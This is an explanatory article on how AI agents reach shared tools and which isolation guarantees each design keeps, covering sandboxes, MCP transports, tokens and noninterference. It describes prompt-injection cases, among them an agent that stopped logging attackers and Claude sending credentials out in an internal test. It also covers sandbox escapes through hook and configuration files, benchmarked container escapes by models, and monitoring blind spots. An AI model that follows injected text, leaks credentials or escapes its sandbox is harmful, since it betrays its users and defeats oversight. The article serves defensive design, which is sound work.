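# How AI agents reach shared tools, and which isolation each design keeps or loses

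## What isolation means when an agent uses a shared tool

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it chooses. The agent acts through tools, which are any programs, services or interfaces, such as a database, a web browser or a command line, that let it read or change something outside the model. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

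Two agents may write to the same database, or one model may read the results of a mail tool and a search tool in the same conversation. Sharing is often the reason a tool exists, but it can also let one customer's data reach another customer, or let the output of one tool change what the agent does with the next. Isolation means preventing this except where somebody has decided to allow it. A common method is the sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code inside it can reach.

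Suppose a help desk runs two agents. Agent A works for customer A and agent B for customer B. The customers are competitors, and neither should learn anything about the other's business. Both agents read and write the same ticket database. They also share a document converter, which accepts a file or a web address, fetches the page if given an address, and returns plain text.

### The path of one tool call

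Suppose customer A files a ticket with a link to an invoice, and agent A has to find out what the invoice says.

1. The agent's program sends the model a conversation. It contains standing instructions, the ticket, and a description of each tool with the arguments the tool takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the converter's name, and the invoice's address as the argument.
3. The program reads the request and either runs the tool or passes the request to the service that does. If the service requires a credential (a secret, such as a key or token, that proves a right to act), the program typically supplies it here.
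4. The converter fetches the address and produces text.
5. The program adds the text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which requests another tool or writes its answer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says of the second step that the model never runs anything on its own. The model receives only the developer's description of the tool and whatever result comes back, not the tool's code. Only the program at step 3 and the services behind it can act, so a check there can stop a bad request before it does anything. The developer loses that opportunity with tools that Anthropic runs itself, including web search and code execution. Anthropic runs these in a loop on its own servers, which may make several calls before it returns a reply, and those calls have normally finished by the time the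 developer's program receives the record.

Step 5 matters as much for isolation. The context window is the text a model can process at one time, and by this step it holds the help desk's instructions, the customer's words and a stranger's invoice. Pirch and colleagues found that four open-source agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, all put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Tools that run one after another in these agents leave their results in the same place, whereas an operating system gives each running program its own memory.

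Prompt injection exploits that arrangement. Somebody places text in material the agent will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. A line in the invoice addressed to the agent would reach the model in the same window as the help desk's real instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by CyberScoop, attributes the problem to how models work, because they only predict the next token, or fragment of text, and make no distinction between data and instructions. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that a caller tricks into using its greater authority for the caller's ends. It advises designers to reduce the risk and the impact, since they cannot count on a cure. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a Check Point executive described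 a company that had agents reading its security logs. Attackers got text into those logs, and an agent followed it as an instruction and stopped recording their activity. More training is not a sure remedy. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

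A sandbox helps with only part of this. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agent code on Linux, distinguishes failures caused by untrusted code from a growing class caused by untrusted data. A sandbox around agent A can block a connection to an unknown address, but it can't detect whether a permitted write to the ticket database follows the customer's wishes or instructions in the invoice. The sandbox also may not cover the tool. Pirch and colleagues note that IronClaw runs tools in a sandbox when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through a separate tool server.

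### Six guarantees

Whether a design isolates an agent depends on which things must stay separate from each other. Six guarantees cover the separations that matter when agents use shared tools. The last refers to a principal, meaning the person, organisation or program on whose authority a request is made.

| Guarantee | Meaning | How the help desk could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Host protection | The agent touches a machine only through the interface on offer. | The converter returns a private configuration file from the machine it runs on. |
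| Separation between agents | One agent cannot see or alter another's work. | Agent B searches for open tickets and receives customer A's as well. |
| Separation between tools | One tool cannot steer the use of another. | A sentence in a converted invoice leads agent A to close tickets in the database. |
| Limited authority | A call carries only the rights its task needs. | Agent A has to read one ticket, but its database key also allows it to delete them all. |
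| Confined data flow | Data leave only by approved routes to approved recipients. | The converter fetches an address that contains ticket text, and so delivers the text to a stranger's server. |
| Attribution | Each action can be traced to an agent and a principal. | Both agents use one database account, and nobody can establish which of them deleted a ticket, or for whom. |

A design can keep one of these kinds of isolation and lose another. If the help desk ran the converter in a flawless sandbox, no document would ever touch the underlying machine, but the converter would still send customer A's data out in a web request. Separate database accounts would provide attribution but do nothing about the invoice. Limited authority is unusual because it is lost before any damage occurs. It fails on the day somebody issues a key with too many permissions, even if no agent ever deletes a ticket.

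Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, instead divide the subject by five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and the whole system and its environment. They classify each attack by the boundary where isolation first breaks. This shows where a failure starts, but not necessarily which guarantees are lost. The hostile invoice, for example, breaks the boundary between agent and tool, but the help desk may lose separation between tools, confined data flow, or both.

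### Confinement, least privilege and complete mediation

The worry about the converter is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives data to a service written by someone else. The confinement problem is how to keep the service from passing that data to anyone except the customer. Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a malfunction, which produces wrong outputs.

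He listed several ways a service could leak a customer's data to the service's owner. It could remember the data until the owner next called it, write them to a file the owner can read, or encode a few bits of them in the bill. He sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all. He first proposed two strict rules, that a confined program must keep no memory between calls and that it must call no other program. Since almost every program relies on others, he judged the second rule impractical and replaced it with a rule of transitivity, which requires that any program a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it.

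The converter can in principle satisfy this rule when it receives a file, provided it keeps nothing from a document after converting it and calls only trusted system software. It cannot satisfy the rule when it receives a web address, because it calls a server that the help desk neither trusts nor controls, and the request itself carries information. Fetching web addresses would cause this problem even if the converter's code had no bugs.

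Lampson's answer for channels that must stay open was to let the caller determine everything that goes into them. His caller was the customer, but the converter is called by agent A, which may be following instructions in the invoice. Somebody other than the agent therefore has to set the permitted addresses in advance, in an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations or actions, with all others blocked).

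Two years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They drew two consequences from complete mediation that matter for agents. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If agents A and B present the same key, the database can check every request and still fail to identify which customer it is serving.

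A third principle from the same list, least common mechanism, applies most directly to shared tools. The principle is to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because each one is a potential path for information to pass between them. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred giving each user a copy of a procedure to having everyone share one. The help desk could easily follow that advice for the converter, but it would be harder for the database if staff want all the tickets in one queue.

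Current agent designs use these principles by name. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a long-lived agent that holds the user's profile and a new, disposable agent for each task. A filter gives the disposable agent only the data the task needs, and a second component checks everything it exchanges with outside services. *Kairos* (2026) aims for complete mediation by treating the model, its tools, its memory and its processes as one unit. Every effect on the outside world must pass through a small, fixed set of channels, where a monitor examines it regardless of whether a script or a tool call produced it.

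The Kairos design assumes that no other channels exist, that the host and the monitor are sound, and, where the model runs remotely, that its provider does not collude with the attacker. Even if all of that holds, the monitor does not follow data through a shared tool outside the boundary. For example, a monitor around agent A can inspect a write on its way to the ticket database but does not see agent B read it an hour later.

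### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined separation by what users can observe. They modelled a system as a machine with a state. Users issue commands that change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on it. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users together. Write obs<sub>B</sub>(*w*) for what B observes after the sequence, and purge<sub>A</sub>(*w*) for the same sequence with A's commands deleted. Then A does not interfere with B if

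$$\mathrm{obs}_B(w) = \mathrm{obs}_B(\mathrm{purge}_A(w)) \quad \text{for every sequence } w.$$

Agents A and B are isolated from each other if deleting A's actions from any sequence of actions doesn't change what B observes, and deleting B's actions doesn't change what A observes. In *Proof of Separability*, Rushby (1982) expressed the closely related idea that each user of a shared machine should see behaviour indistinguishable from that of a private machine.

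The ticket database does not satisfy the formula. If agent A opens a ticket about a late delivery and agent B then lists all tickets, B sees one ticket. With A's action deleted, B sees none, so the two sides of the equation differ. Showing each agent only its own customer's tickets may not be enough to fix this. If the database numbers all tickets in a single series, the first ticket B opens is number 2 when A has already opened one and number 1 when A has not. Numbering each customer's tickets separately removes that difference. If the help desk also separates all other shared state, including the search index and the storage quota, it will end up with two databases running on one machine.

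The same failure occurs in any tool whose common writable state is useful for sharing, meaning that A can write at least one thing that changes something B later reads. In a sequence of just that write and that read, deleting the write changes what B reads. One such sequence is enough to violate the definition, which covers all sequences. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If one user's power to create, write, modify or delete the file does not interfere with a second user, the second user will always find the file missing, whatever the first one does.

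A useful shared store therefore cannot offer complete noninterference, and its designers have to choose which influences to permit. The 1982 framework allows this because a policy is a set of noninterference assertions, which can exempt particular commands. The help desk might let agent A affect agent B only by posting to a shared list of known outages. The framework also doesn't assume that influence passes along a chain automatically, so a policy can let A influence a human reviewer, and the reviewer influence B, while forbidding any direct path from A to B.

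Of the six guarantees, separation between agents comes closest to this definition, but the two don't match exactly. If agent A floods the converter until it refuses B's documents, B's observations change and the formula fails, even though A has neither seen nor altered B's work. Limited authority and attribution need their own tests, because an unused right to delete tickets or a shared account doesn't change what any agent observes.

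The formula also depends on what the model of the system covers. *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes from a Purdue University course, lists three assumptions: the initial state contains nothing sensitive, information enters only through commands, and users obtain it only through outputs. A real ticket database can violate the first assumption from the day it opens. If the help desk has imported customer A's old tickets, agent B could read all of them and the equation would still hold, because no command from A put them there.

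A language model can produce different outputs from the same inputs, so testing isolation means comparing the probabilities of those outputs. *PACE* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, uses this standard, called probabilistic noninterference, as a yardstick but does not claim to meet it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a version of it for a small programming language in which every value carries a label that marks it as secret or untrusted where necessary. Attacks on an agent written in that language succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on a set of banking tasks.

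Garby and colleagues also show how an earlier system, CaMeL, can leak a secret through an ordinary retry loop. CaMeL tracks the flow of data inside the loop but does not track the loop itself. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on the secret, so an attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. This kind of guarantee covers only what the system tracks. For agent A, it could cover the agent's own program and every value inside it, but not the converter or the ticket database, which agent B also uses.

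## Running the tool on the agent's own machine or inside its sandbox

An agent can run its tools on the same computer it runs on. Suppose an engineer uses a coding agent on her laptop to repair the help desk's document converter. The agent reads the converter's source code, edits it and runs tests. The control loop is the agent's own program, which carries out the model's requests. The code is whatever the agent executes while it works, such as a test script it has just written. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to the agent, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agent applications use to find and call tools.

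The loop, the code and the tool server can each run directly on the laptop, in a sandbox on the laptop, or on a remote machine, and they don't have to run in the same place. If only the code runs in a sandbox, the loop sends a request to run the tests into the sandbox and gets the output back. A request to an MCP server running directly on the laptop never enters the sandbox, so the server can typically read and change whatever the engineer can.

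### Which kernel the code relies on

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and network connections. A program must request access to any of these through a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls. A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and software called a hypervisor runs virtual machines on a physical computer.

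| Sandbox | What separates the code from the host | Kernel that handles its system calls |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Rules about files and network addresses | The host's, which also enforces the rules |
| Container | A private view of files, processes and network | The host's |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | gVisor's, which makes a narrower set of calls to the host's |
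| MicroVM | A hypervisor and a few virtual devices | A stripped-down guest kernel |
| Full virtual machine | A hypervisor and a fuller set of virtual devices | A complete guest kernel |

A single flaw in the shared kernel can let code escape a container, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the Kubernetes container platform. gVisor exposes less of the host's kernel but slows down programs that make many system calls. *Sandlock* adds that gVisor can cause compatibility problems for build tools, and that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

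An agent that takes over its own system inside a microVM has still not reached the host. Bhardwaj, quoted in The Stack, argues that even an agent with root (full administrator rights) or control of the guest kernel would have to get through the emulated disks and network cards or the interface of the hypervisor (the program that manages the virtual machine). He considers escape possible but substantially harder.

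Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, agrees that containers are weaker than microVMs. He leaves open how Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, compares with them, because that depends on the attacker. Of the 22 sandboxes in his table, 12 run the agent on a separate kernel, but the ones built into Claude Code, Codex and Gemini do not. In his informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, though he recruited partly through his own professional network, so the figure may not hold more widely.

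The ranking in the table rests mostly on reasoning about design. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested containers but not hypervisor escapes. The researchers gave each model a command line inside a container with a known weakness, and counted an escape if the model read a file on the machine outside. The weaknesses in the 18 tasks ranged from careless settings, which an operator can correct, to kernel flaws, which need patches.

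No model in the original March 2026 results solved any task in the two hardest grades. But according to OpenAI, two of its agents separately gained root in July on the virtual machine that held their test sandbox. Marchand and colleagues have since added Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April, which solved every task at least once in five attempts. It had forty times the original token budget, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the older scores clearly don't show how well a container holds a current model. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker, a common container system, as insufficient by default. They also cite NCSC guidance that a hypervisor should be the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the code doesn't need.

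### Three designs for three kinds of user

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described three products with different forms of isolation. The form chosen for each product depended largely on which files the agent needed and whether the user could judge what the agent was about to do.

Anthropic runs everything in claude.ai, its chat service, on its own servers. Code the model writes runs in a gVisor container whose files last only for that session. No code runs on the user's computer, so the design protects that machine almost completely. The remaining danger is to Anthropic's own infrastructure and to other customers' sessions, and the company spent most of its preparation on work such as network configuration and authentication between internal services. However, the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files, so the engineer would have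 to upload the converter's source code and copy the results back.

Claude Code, a coding agent, works directly on the user's files. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic reports that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

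Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can now write inside the project folder without asking, and has no network access by default. When the model requests a shell command, the loop runs it in the sandbox, and the kernel applies the same limits to every program the command starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system because an application can inspect a command before it runs but cannot see or control what the command then launches. The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access could send out private keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

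The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures interruptions, not safety, although users who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. An optional automatic mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, which lets through about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

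Approval is weakest when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, namely blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credential file out of the agent's reach. The default sandbox rules restrict writing more than reading, so a credential file elsewhere on the laptop needs its own protection.

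Claude Cowork, the third product, is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to understand shell commands. Its first version put the loop, the code and the local MCP servers in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chose a folder to share, and credentials stayed in the host's password store. Unlike in Claude Code, no process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so an injected prompt could not trigger one.

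### Moving the loop and the tool servers

Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop out of the virtual machine and onto the user's system. Before the move, any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the whole product unusable. Now Claude can still respond after such a failure and help the user find the fault. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs.

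That is a fair description of the code, but other actions moved with the loop. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a local session reads and writes files in connected folders, and fetches web pages, directly on the device. The application's permission system checks these actions. The hypervisor no longer separates them from the host, so protecting the host depends on the application checking every action correctly.

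Anthropic moved the local MCP servers out of the virtual machine for other reasons. Inside it, they were hard to audit, updates to the machine could break the software they depended on, and some needed a database or another program on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. The move removed a boundary around the servers' own code, so a faulty or malicious server can now act on the host directly, with whatever rights the operating system gives it.

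Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a similar arrangement in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each coding agent in a microVM. Local MCP servers that users register through its gateway run on the host. If one of them starts a container, it uses the host's copy of Docker, while the agent can reach only a separate copy inside the microVM. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also leaves out MCP servers and the agent's file tools. To cover these, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* offers a separate sandbox runtime that puts the entire Claude Code process and its MCP servers under the same kind of operating-system rules.

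On a server, moving the loop out of the sandbox can strengthen isolation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first kept the loop, the session's records, the credentials and the generated code in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost, and an attacker could get the credentials just by injecting an instruction that made the model read its own environment. The loop now runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, while the credentials stay where generated code can't reach them. Sessions also no longer wait for a container they may not need, which cut the median delay before the first output by about 60%. The loop in this service moved to another part of Anthropic's infrastructure, whereas Cowork's loop moved onto the computer that the virtual machine was supposed to protect.

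By October 2026, Cowork ran both the loop and the code in a temporary cloud sandbox by default. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that a cloud session can still use the user's local folders, local MCP servers and browser through the desktop app while the app is open and connected.

| Design | Control loop | Code the agent runs | Local tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|
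| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | None on the user's computer |
| Claude Code with its built-in sandbox | User's computer | Operating-system sandbox for shell commands | User's computer |
| Claude Code in the sandbox runtime | Operating-system sandbox | Operating-system sandbox | Operating-system sandbox |
| Cowork, first version | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |
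| Cowork, later local version | User's computer | Virtual machine | User's computer |
| Cowork, cloud version | Cloud sandbox | Cloud sandbox | User's computer, through the desktop app |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | MicroVM | User's computer |

The choice among these placements affects host protection far more than separation between tools, because the loop adds every tool's output to the same context window wherever it runs. Local isolation also doesn't keep files private from the model's provider. Anthropic points out that Claude Code sends the files it reads to the provider with or without a sandbox. Any network access can leak further data, even through an approved domain.

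### Files that both sides can use

The engineer needs the repaired converter back on her laptop, so she has to pass files between the agent and the host. The usual method is a mount, which makes a folder on the host appear inside the sandbox. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or writable without permission to delete.

Docker gives the engineer three options. She can mount nothing, in which case the agent works on files that exist only in the sandbox. She can mount her project folder directly, so that the agent's changes appear on her laptop immediately. Or she can use clone mode, in which the agent can read the original folder but edits a private copy, and she fetches the changes she wants. Clone mode also suits two agents working on the same project, because each edits its own copy. With a direct mount, they could overwrite each other's files however strong their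 virtual machines are. Clone mode doesn't protect secrets, because the agent can still read any password stored in the original folder.

A mount that is too broad can undo much of the isolation a hypervisor provides. In July 2026, Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reported that the security firm Accomplish AI had escaped Cowork's local virtual machine on a Mac. The virtual machine had a writable mount of the Mac's file system, so an agent that gained root in the guest could read and change files outside the folder the user had chosen. Anthropic had written that nothing on the host was visible except the chosen folder and Claude's settings folder, but the finding suggests this was true only while the agent lacked root.

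Anthropic's account distinguishes protections that still work when an agent has root in the guest from those that don't. Of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, the hypervisor side enforces two and the guest enforces four. A limit on which files the agent can see should be enforced on the hypervisor side, because an agent with root may be able to remove a limit enforced in the guest. According to Techzine, Anthropic classified the report as informative and released no specific patch, but the new cloud default means most users no longer depend on the local virtual machine.

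Even a mount limited to one folder is risky, because some project files control what other programs do. These include build scripts, editor settings, the agent's own configuration, and hooks, which are commands that a program runs automatically at certain events. If the agent can write such a file and a program on the host later uses it, that program can do things the sandbox forbids the agent to do. The host program then becomes a confused deputy, even though the sandbox has enforced all its rules.

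*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes ways to escape the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could escape by writing something that trusted software outside the sandbox later executed, read or accepted as harmless, so it did not have to break the sandbox itself. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had issued patches, while Google downgraded its two cases. A stronger kernel boundary would not have prevented this kind of failure, because the file reaches the host through a folder that the user deliberately shared.

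NVIDIA recommends always blocking the agent from modifying an application's configuration files, even inside the workspace. Users should not be able to approve such a change either, and should edit the file themselves if they want one. NVIDIA accepts case-by-case approval for most other writes outside the workspace. The stricter rule makes sense given the 93% approval rate, because one careless approval could add a hook or an MCP server that runs outside the sandbox in every later session.

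The sandbox runtime for Claude Code follows part of this advice. It automatically blocks writes to Git hooks, shell startup files and the project's MCP configuration. On macOS it checks each write as it happens. On Linux it lists the protected files at startup, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates later. Anthropic tells users to protect the other configuration paths themselves, and to review the writable folders after the agent has worked unattended.

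NVIDIA's rule cannot cover every file that a host program will run. If the engineer asks the agent to change the converter's build script, the agent has to write a file that is meant to be run. She can run the build inside the sandbox, or inspect the script before running it on her laptop. Docker advises users to review such files as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger. It also warns that Git's ordinary list of changes does not include Git hooks, which users must check separately.

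It also matters whether an agent reads a project's settings before or after the user decides to trust the folder. Claude Code used to read them at startup, before asking. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had consented. In response, Anthropic made Claude Code wait until the user accepts before it reads any of the project's configuration. Rashidi used the US National Vulnerability Database to confirm two patched flaws at this pre-consent stage, one of which could have exposed API keys.

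### Activity that security software cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack. EDR monitors the programs and files that the host's operating system manages. A virtual machine isolates the agent from the host, but it also prevents the host's EDR from inspecting what the agent does. The virtual machine manages its own programs and files, so EDR can detect only a single hypervisor process. Corporate security teams told Anthropic about this problem while evaluating Cowork.

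Code in an operating-system sandbox still runs as ordinary processes on the host's kernel, so the sandbox doesn't create the same blind spot. Moving Cowork's loop and MCP servers onto the host should likewise have made their activity easier to observe, though it also weakened their confinement. The code in the virtual machine remained hidden. Anthropic partly compensates with an event log that administrators can export afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

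In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* said that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of use. By October, according to Anthropic, the Compliance API included it. This helps with attribution, but the records come from Anthropic's own systems. Customers cannot use EDR to check whether the records are complete, because EDR cannot monitor activity inside the local virtual machine or the cloud sandbox.

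## Calling a tool over the network

Suppose the help desk stops maintaining its own converter and subscribes to one that another company runs. Agent A now sends each invoice over the internet, and the provider's computers convert it and return the text. The converter's code no longer runs on the help desk's machines, so a bug in it can't directly expose the help desk's files. But the help desk can't read that code or choose which version runs, and it has to give every invoice to the provider.

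### A child process or a remote service

An MCP client is the part of an agent's program that exchanges messages with tool servers. It can use two standard transports, one local and one remote.

Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies the local transport. The client starts the server as a child process, and the two exchange messages, one per line, through the server's standard input and output. The client stops the server by closing that input, and should restart it after a crash. The server needs no network address, so outsiders have nothing to connect to. But it runs with the client's privileges, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting it in a sandbox with as few privileges as possible.

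Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specifies the remote transport. The server is an independent process that accepts web requests from many clients at one address.

| | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | User's machine | Provider's machine |
| Who starts and stops it | The client | The provider |
| Who can fix the version | The user | The provider |
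| How the server gets credentials | From its environment on the user's machine | From the client, with each request |
| Where the arguments go | To a local process, which may send them on | To the provider, which may send them on |

A company can run its own remote server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a research preview of tunnels that connect Claude to servers inside a customer's private network. A company that runs its own server this way controls the code and the version, but the results still go to Anthropic's model. Users of the more than 950 servers in Claude's directory generally don't have that control.

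### The path of a remote call

Authorization is optional in MCP. For servers that require it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a procedure based on OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The first call to the converter would go as follows.

1. **Discovery.** The client contacts the converter without a credential. The converter refuses the request and tells the client where to find its authorization server, which is the service that issues tokens for it.
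2. **Registration.** The client identifies itself to the authorization server, for example by giving the web address of a document that describes it.
3. **Authentication.** The client opens a browser, where a member of staff logs in and approves the access. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. To make the exchange, the client must also present a secret it generated earlier, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.
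4. **Request.** The client fetches the list of tools and gives the model their descriptions. When the model chooses the converter, the client sends a web request containing the tool's name, the arguments and the token.
5. **Execution.** The converter checks the token and does the work on the provider's machine. It may call other services along the way.
6. **Result.** The converter returns a single reply, or a stream of progress messages that ends with the result. The client adds the result to the context window.

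Later calls begin at step 4 while the token is valid. The client must send the token with every request, and the converter must check it every time, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Step 6 is the same as for a local tool, so moving the converter to another company's machine does not protect against prompt injection.

### What the host and the provider receive

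The remote converter shares no kernel, hypervisor or disk with agent A, so it cannot use the sandbox escapes that threaten a local design. But the client still has to process what the server sends. During discovery, for example, it fetches addresses the server supplies. A malicious server could supply an address inside the help desk's private network, and the client would become a confused deputy by sending a request there. Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends that clients block private addresses and apply the same checks to redirects. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* reports that in 2025 a flaw in mcp-remote, a local helper program for connecting to remote servers, let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine.

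The larger loss is in confined data flow. The help desk could largely enforce Lampson's confinement rules on a local converter by running it without network access and deleting its files after each document. With a remote converter, it can only trust the provider to delete the invoices and not pass them to anyone else. An allowlist doesn't solve this, because it has to include the converter's address, and agent A can then send any text it holds to that address.

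Attribution also depends partly on the provider. The help desk can record what agent A sent and received, but only the provider can record what happened at step 5. The July 2026 revision of MCP standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers. According to the Model Context Protocol project, a single trace can now follow a call from the client through the server to the services behind it. The help desk benefits only if the provider keeps and shares these trace records.

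### Tokens for one named service

Suppose the help desk also uses a remote calendar, and the same authorization server issues tokens for the calendar and the converter. When the client requests a token, it must give the address of the server the token is for. The authorization server ties the token to that address, known as the token's audience. The converter must reject any token with a different audience.

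If the converter skipped this check, it would also accept tokens for the calendar. Someone who stole a calendar token, perhaps from the calendar's logs, could then pose as the help desk to the converter and read any documents stored there. The calendar's operator could do the same without stealing anything, because it receives the token with every request.

A related failure occurs when a server forwards the token it received. If the converter saved its output in a storage service and presented agent A's token there, the storage service might wrongly treat the token as already checked by the converter. Its logs could also show the wrong source for the request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this forwarding, which is also a risk with gateways. The converter must get a separate token for the storage service.

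Clients must name the intended server even if the authorization server ignores the information, so the token is bound to that server only if the authorization server supports this. Scopes, not the audience, limit what the token can do at the intended server. They list permissions such as reading or writing files. A server can state which scopes a request needs, so that the client asks only for those. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope in the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use.

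If a later call needs another permission, the client requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, so that it keeps the permissions other operations need. But if agent A has to delete one document, its later requests to read documents may also carry the right to delete them. The limits on an agent's authority can therefore weaken over a long task, even when each request for permission was reasonable.

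### The revision of 28 July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening handshake and protocol sessions in a version released on 28 July. Previously, a client and server first agreed on a protocol version and capabilities, and the server could then issue a session ID that the client attached to every later request. Sessions let a server keep information from earlier calls, but they often tied a client to one copy of the server or required all copies to share a session store. Each request now carries the version and capabilities, so any copy can answer it.

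Alexander (2026) argued in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, that they had never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for each tool call, while most desktop clients kept one for as long as the application ran. If a server stored a shopping basket in the session, ChatGPT would lose it before the next call, and those desktop clients would share it across every conversation. The server's developer could not know which would happen. Few servers depended on sessions. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not refer to a session ID in their own code, and 2.5% stored application data under one.

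A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns an explicit handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. This lets agents share some state and keep the rest separate. In Alexander's example, several sub-agents researching products for a single order need the same basket but separate browsers. Sessions can't provide both, because sharing one would mix up the browsers and giving each sub-agent its own would split the basket. With handles, the main agent can give every sub-agent the same basket ID while each creates its own browser ID.

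Clients should also include their name and version in each request. This can help with debugging, but a program can put any name there, so attribution has to be based on the token.

### A handle in the model's context

Suppose customer A sends the help desk a 300-page contract, which is too long to convert into a single result. The converter offers one tool that opens a document and another that reads a page.

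1. Agent A opens the contract. The converter stores it and returns the handle `doc_k7Qx`, shortened here for readability.
2. The client adds this result to agent A's context window.
3. The model asks for page 212 and includes `doc_k7Qx` as an argument.
4. Agent A writes a summary in the ticket and adds the handle so that a colleague can find the contract.

The handle is now in the context window, the saved conversation and the ticket database. Agent B, which works for customer B, finds the ticket and sends `doc_k7Qx` to the converter. Whether Agent B receives the contract depends on how the converter looks up documents.

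| Token with the request | Lookup by handle alone | Lookup by caller and handle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A's | Contract | Contract |
| Agent B's | Contract | Refusal |
| One token that both agents share | Contract | Contract |

If the server looks up the contract by handle alone, anyone with a copy of the handle can get it. Model Context Protocol's security guidance therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends storing the data under both the user's identity and the handle. The server must take the identity from the verified token, because a caller could put any identity in an argument.

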